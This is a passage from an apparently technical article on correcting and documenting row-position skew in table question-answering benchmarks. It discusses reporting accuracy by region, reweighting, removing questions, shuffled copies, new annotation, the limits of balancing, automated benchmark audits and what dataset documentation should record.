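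This measure can show that a model ignored part of a table, but to find out whether the model used the rows equally, a builder has to count how many questions use each row, keeping questions about the whole table separate. A pilot takes little effort when a model writes the questions. The builder can give the model the same hundred tables with their rows in the original order and in reverse, then check whether its questions stay with the same facts or with the same places in the table.

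## Correcting and reporting on a dataset that already exists

Highlighting rows or using software to pick one at random helps only while people or models are still writing questions. Once a dataset is finished, its makers have five options. In order of increasing effort, they can report accuracy by table region, reweight the questions, drop some from regions with too many, add copies of questions with the table rows shuffled, or write new questions about regions with too few. All five require an audit first to identify each question's evidence rows.

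Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions with one evidence row each. Its makers wanted the rows spread evenly, but 600 are in the top third of their tables, 250 in the middle third and 150 in the bottom third. The earlier example had the same shares, and in it model A scored higher than model B on the benchmark but lower with even coverage.

### Reporting accuracy by region

Anyone with a model's saved answers can split them by table region without rerunning the model. In the example, a reader could see that model A gets worse further down the table while model B gets better, and could weight the regional scores to suit the intended use.

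Probably every table benchmark should report accuracy by table region, but readers may make too much of results from regions with few questions. Model A's 50% accuracy at the bottom is based on 150 questions and has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for its 80% at the top. Finer regions contain fewer questions and so have larger errors, which is why each figure needs its question count beside it.

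### Reweighting

Reweighting produces a single score adjusted to the reference distribution. Each question's weight is the share of questions its region should have divided by the share it has. For an even spread, the weights are 0.333/0.60 = 0.56 at the top, 0.333/0.25 = 1.33 in the middle and 0.333/0.15 = 2.22 at the bottom. These weights lower model A's score to the 63.3% it would have with even coverage.

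The price is precision, because the score now depends heavily on a few questions. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, where v_i is the weight of question i:

n_eff = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (600 × 0.56² + 250 × 1.33² + 150 × 2.22²), or about 730, so the weighted score is roughly as precise as an unweighted score from 730 questions. The formula assumes that results vary equally in every region. Model A's weighted score is a little less precise than the formula predicts, with its standard error rising from 1.4 to 1.8 points, because its accuracy in the two heavily weighted regions is closer to 50%, where results vary most.

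Weighting can't correct for a region with no questions, and it makes the score unreliable when a region has very few. If the split were 700, 295 and 5, each question about the bottom region would have a weight of 67, and a single lucky guess would raise the score by 6.7 points. The effective sample size would be about 44. Adding questions about the other regions would barely help, because with three equally important regions the effective sample size can't exceed nine times the number of questions in the smallest region.

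Reweighting also magnifies anything unusual about a region with few questions. If 60 of the 150 bottom questions were about a totals row, reweighting would raise their share of the score from 6% to 13%. Reweighting is a good choice when every region has at least a hundred or so fairly typical questions and the dataset's makers want to keep old results comparable.

### Dropping questions from crowded regions

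Balancing the example by removing questions leaves 150 from each region, or 450 in total, which is fewer than the 730 effective questions that weighting preserves. Removal makes sense mainly when each question is expensive to run, or when the dataset's makers expect users to ignore the weights and compute plain accuracy.

Researchers have more often removed items because they contained answer cues. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the hypotheses in SNLI's training data for short phrases that occurred disproportionately with one label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. The researchers removed every training item containing a phrase whose link to a label exceeded a chosen threshold, balanced the labels, and retrained three language-inference models that predate BERT. For comparison, they also removed the same number of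 items at random. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for one of the models, ESIM. The hard test items are those whose phrases all point to a wrong label.

| Training data kept | All items, random removal | All items, targeted removal | Hard items, random removal | Hard items, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.6 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| 67.4% | 86.9 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 70.9 |
| 43.8% | 85.9 | 83.8 | 64.2 | 68.8 |
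| 19.8% | 83.6 | 78.6 | 62.2 | 63.6 |
| 4.0% | 76.8 | 65.3 | 48.9 | 53.8 |

Removing a third of the data raised the score on hard items by 2.7 points and lowered the overall score by 1.4. Keeping only a fifth lowered both scores. On MultiNLI, which has weaker cues, the best result on hard items was a gain of 0.8 points, with a drop of 3.5 overall.

These results are for training sets. Removing questions from a test set changes what the score measures rather than what a model learns. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, because their answers were easy to predict from the text. A model fine-tuned on similar questions had scored 44.7 without the video and 57.1 with it. On the remaining questions it scored 32.0 and 48.7, so the gain from seeing the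 video rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gain unchanged on average.

The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the result as a separate benchmark. When a dataset has too many questions about one part of its tables, removing some of them at random within each question type can avoid most of this change in the mix.

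### Adding shuffled copies

The dataset's makers can also keep every question and add copies with the table's rows in random order. This spreads the evidence evenly over row positions, which is useful if they worry that models do better when the evidence is near the top. It works only for questions that don't depend on row order.

Shuffling the rows can move Arvania to eighth place, but the question is still about Arvania. If the lower rows in the original tables tend to have missing values or obscure names, shuffled copies won't test whether models can handle them. Five versions of 1,000 questions also give 5,000 answers to only 1,000 distinct questions, so a standard error that treats the answers as independent will be too small.

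The shuffled score should appear beside the original one, because real medal tables are usually sorted, and a model that uses that order sensibly would lose credit if only the shuffled score counted.

### Writing new questions

Only new questions can cover the parts of a dataset that annotators ignored. In *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2020) added such questions when they turned HybridQA into OTT-QA, a benchmark in which a system must first find the right table. They had gathered more than 400,000 tables for systems to search, but every existing question was about one of HybridQA's 13,000 original tables. Fearing that models could exploit this, they randomly sampled 1,100 of the new tables and collected 2,200 questions about them. Most of these went into the development and test sets, which contain 4,372 questions in total, including about 2,000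 from HybridQA.

This broadened the choice of tables but not the choice of rows within them. Because the researchers followed HybridQA's annotation process, any preference for early rows that remained despite its highlighting could easily have carried over.

More data from an unchanged process doesn't remove a bias, as Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show with a simple model. Suppose a word is equally likely to appear with either of two labels, but annotators discard a fraction r of their drafts in which it appears with the less expected one. The share of the word's items with the expected label then settles at

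p = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is two thirds, and a larger dataset only brings the observed figure closer to two thirds. The same applies to table rows. If annotators' ideas for questions were spread evenly across the rows but they discarded half of those about rows below the top third, the top third would supply 50% of the questions in a dataset of any size.

New questions therefore need a new rule, such as highlighting one random row in the bottom third and requiring annotators to use it. If the makers also reweight, they don't need many new questions. In the example, adding 100 questions about bottom rows would raise the effective sample size from 730 to about 930, while adding 100 about top rows would raise it only to about 745. At HybridQA's rate of 38 cents a question, 100 questions would cost $38 before checking. Bringing all three regions to 600 questions each would take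 800 new questions and cost about $300.

The new questions may differ from the old ones in more than the rows they ask about. If new annotators write harder questions, and write them only about the bottom third of each table, models will seem to be bad at reading the bottom of tables. Having the new annotators also write some questions about top rows allows a comparison between top and bottom rows within the same group's work.

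Editing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. For example, changing "Arvania" to "Hestria" in a question about gold medals moves the evidence from row 1 to row 8 and changes the answer from 14 to 3. But edits can introduce their own artefacts, particularly in true-or-false tasks. Gardner and colleagues calculate that edits remove links between words and labels most reliably when they change the label about half the time. They compared two sets of human edits. In BoolQ, the edits changed the label a little under half the time for a typical word, and almost all the detectable links disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the links were about as strong as before. If an editor replaces "amazing" with "awful" whenever a review becomes negative, both words still predict the label as well as they did before.

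### Whether balancing one feature upsets another

Correcting for row position can disturb other features of a dataset. Suppose that in the example, comparisons make up half of the questions about top rows, 30% of those about middle rows and 10% of those about bottom rows. Comparisons are then 39% of the dataset, but reweighting by region cuts their share of the score to 30%. A model that is poor at comparisons would therefore gain from a correction meant only for row position.

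Weighting by region and question type together fixes this, but the groups quickly become small as features are added. Three regions, four question types and three table lengths make 36 groups, with an average of about 28 questions each. Survey statisticians often use raking instead. Raking adjusts the weights to match the target for one feature, then the next, and repeats until all the totals fit. It can't correct for features that nobody has recorded.

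Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of balancing removes every misleading regularity. They discuss a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that a usable level of balancing exists between these two. They also think some regularities are worth keeping, because readers often need a default assumption when context is missing. They accept that balancing removes some misleading regularities and can improve models.

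Later work has mostly refined this argument instead of rebutting it. *When More is Less* (2023) combined patient data from two hospitals and found that balancing how common a disease was in each often helped but sometimes didn't, partly because it meant discarding data. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) propose leaving the bias in the training data, or even strengthening it, and testing on items that go against it. They argue that filtering leaves subtle biases that are harder to track. Removing such items from the training data lowered accuracy on similar test items by an average of 15.8 points when the items were picked one way and 31.8 when they were picked another. Putting a small number back helped a great deal. A developer fine-tuning a model on table questions that are mostly about early rows might likewise gain a lot from adding a few about lower rows, though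 nobody seems to have tried it.

There is also evidence that removing examples can weaken many cues at once. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that an earlier method had selected as neither too easy nor too hard for a model, and found far fewer links between words and labels than in a random sample of the same size.

The objection is strongest for training data, because a model can learn any regularity that remains. A test set that models never train on only needs to draw its questions from each region in stated proportions. Its makers can achieve that, but they shouldn't describe the result as free of bias.

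They can also search for regularities they haven't thought of. Brown and colleagues split a test set into five parts, trained a language model on only the text of four, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. On VSI-Bench this raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7, so a model could learn a lot from the questions without watching the videos. For tables, a similar test could give a model the question and the number of rows, but none of the contents, and ask which region holds the evidence. Always answering "top" would be right 60% of the time in the example. If a model were still right more than a third of the time after balancing, it might have learned that questions with "fewest" tend to concern the last row. All the questions about one table should go in the same part. Finding no regularities is only weak evidence that none exist, because a stronger model might find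 some.

### What automated audits check

Language models now audit benchmarks on a large scale, but the main systems don't look for position skew. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong reference answers, in 25.7% of the tasks. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of the 56 findings they checked and at least partly agreed with 91%.

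The auditor judges each task separately on its instruction, software environment and scoring. It must consider whether most of five competent people, given only the prompt, would produce an answer that the scoring accepts. The three questions about Arvania, Belmora and Cordell would pass, as would a thousand similar ones. The tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) also works task by task, checking the instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment against one another.

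Adding a check for skew should be fairly easy. The auditing model already opens each task's files, at about 60 cents per task, so it could also record which rows contain the evidence, and ordinary software could count them. People would need to check a sample of these records, as with any labels from a model.

Removing the items an audit flags can also skew a dataset. When Wang and colleagues excluded flagged tasks, average scores on two coding benchmarks rose by nearly 10% and some models changed rank. They recommend publishing such scores alongside the originals. If an audit of table questions flagged mostly those about bottom rows, perhaps because footnotes there made the questions ambiguous, removing them would skew the dataset further towards the top rows. The makers should therefore recount the questions about each table region after a removal.

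*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) comes closer to what is needed because it compares a dataset-wide figure with chance. On MMStar, a test of questions about images, it measured a "zero-gain rate" of 20.2%, only 3.2 percentage points above chance. It advises reporting any claimed defect with its chance level, margin of error and range across models.

### What the documentation should state

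Most of the uncertainty about existing table benchmarks comes from records that nobody kept, though keeping them takes little effort while annotators are working. Here is what might be published with the example dataset after 100 bottom questions are added. The figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence rows | Row numbers for all 1,100 questions. A hand check of 200 found errors in 3% at the top and 6% at the bottom. |
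| Position histogram | Ten bars, with the count expected from an even spread beside each. By thirds: 600, 250 and 250, against 367 each. |
| Highlighting rule | None for the first 1,000 questions. For the rest, one random row from the bottom third, which the annotator could not change. |
| Compliance rate | 94 of the first 100 drafts needed the highlighted row. Annotators replaced the other six. |
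| Annotator identifiers | A code for each question's writer. The most prolific of 31 people wrote 9%. |
| Scores by region | Model A: 80%, 60% and 50%. Plain average over questions 68.6%, evenly weighted 63.3%. |

The compliance rate should exclude token mentions of the highlighted row, and it means little unless the rate expected by chance is reported with it. In the earlier example based on QTSumm's rule, when five rows were highlighted, chance alone gave 74% compliance, so a reported rate of 80% would be weak evidence that the rule worked.

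Annotator codes can be anonymous and still let readers check whether one person caused a skew and test models on questions from annotators whose work wasn't in the training data. If a language model wrote the questions, the equivalent information is the model's name and version, the full prompt, and whether the model or ordinary software chose the rows.
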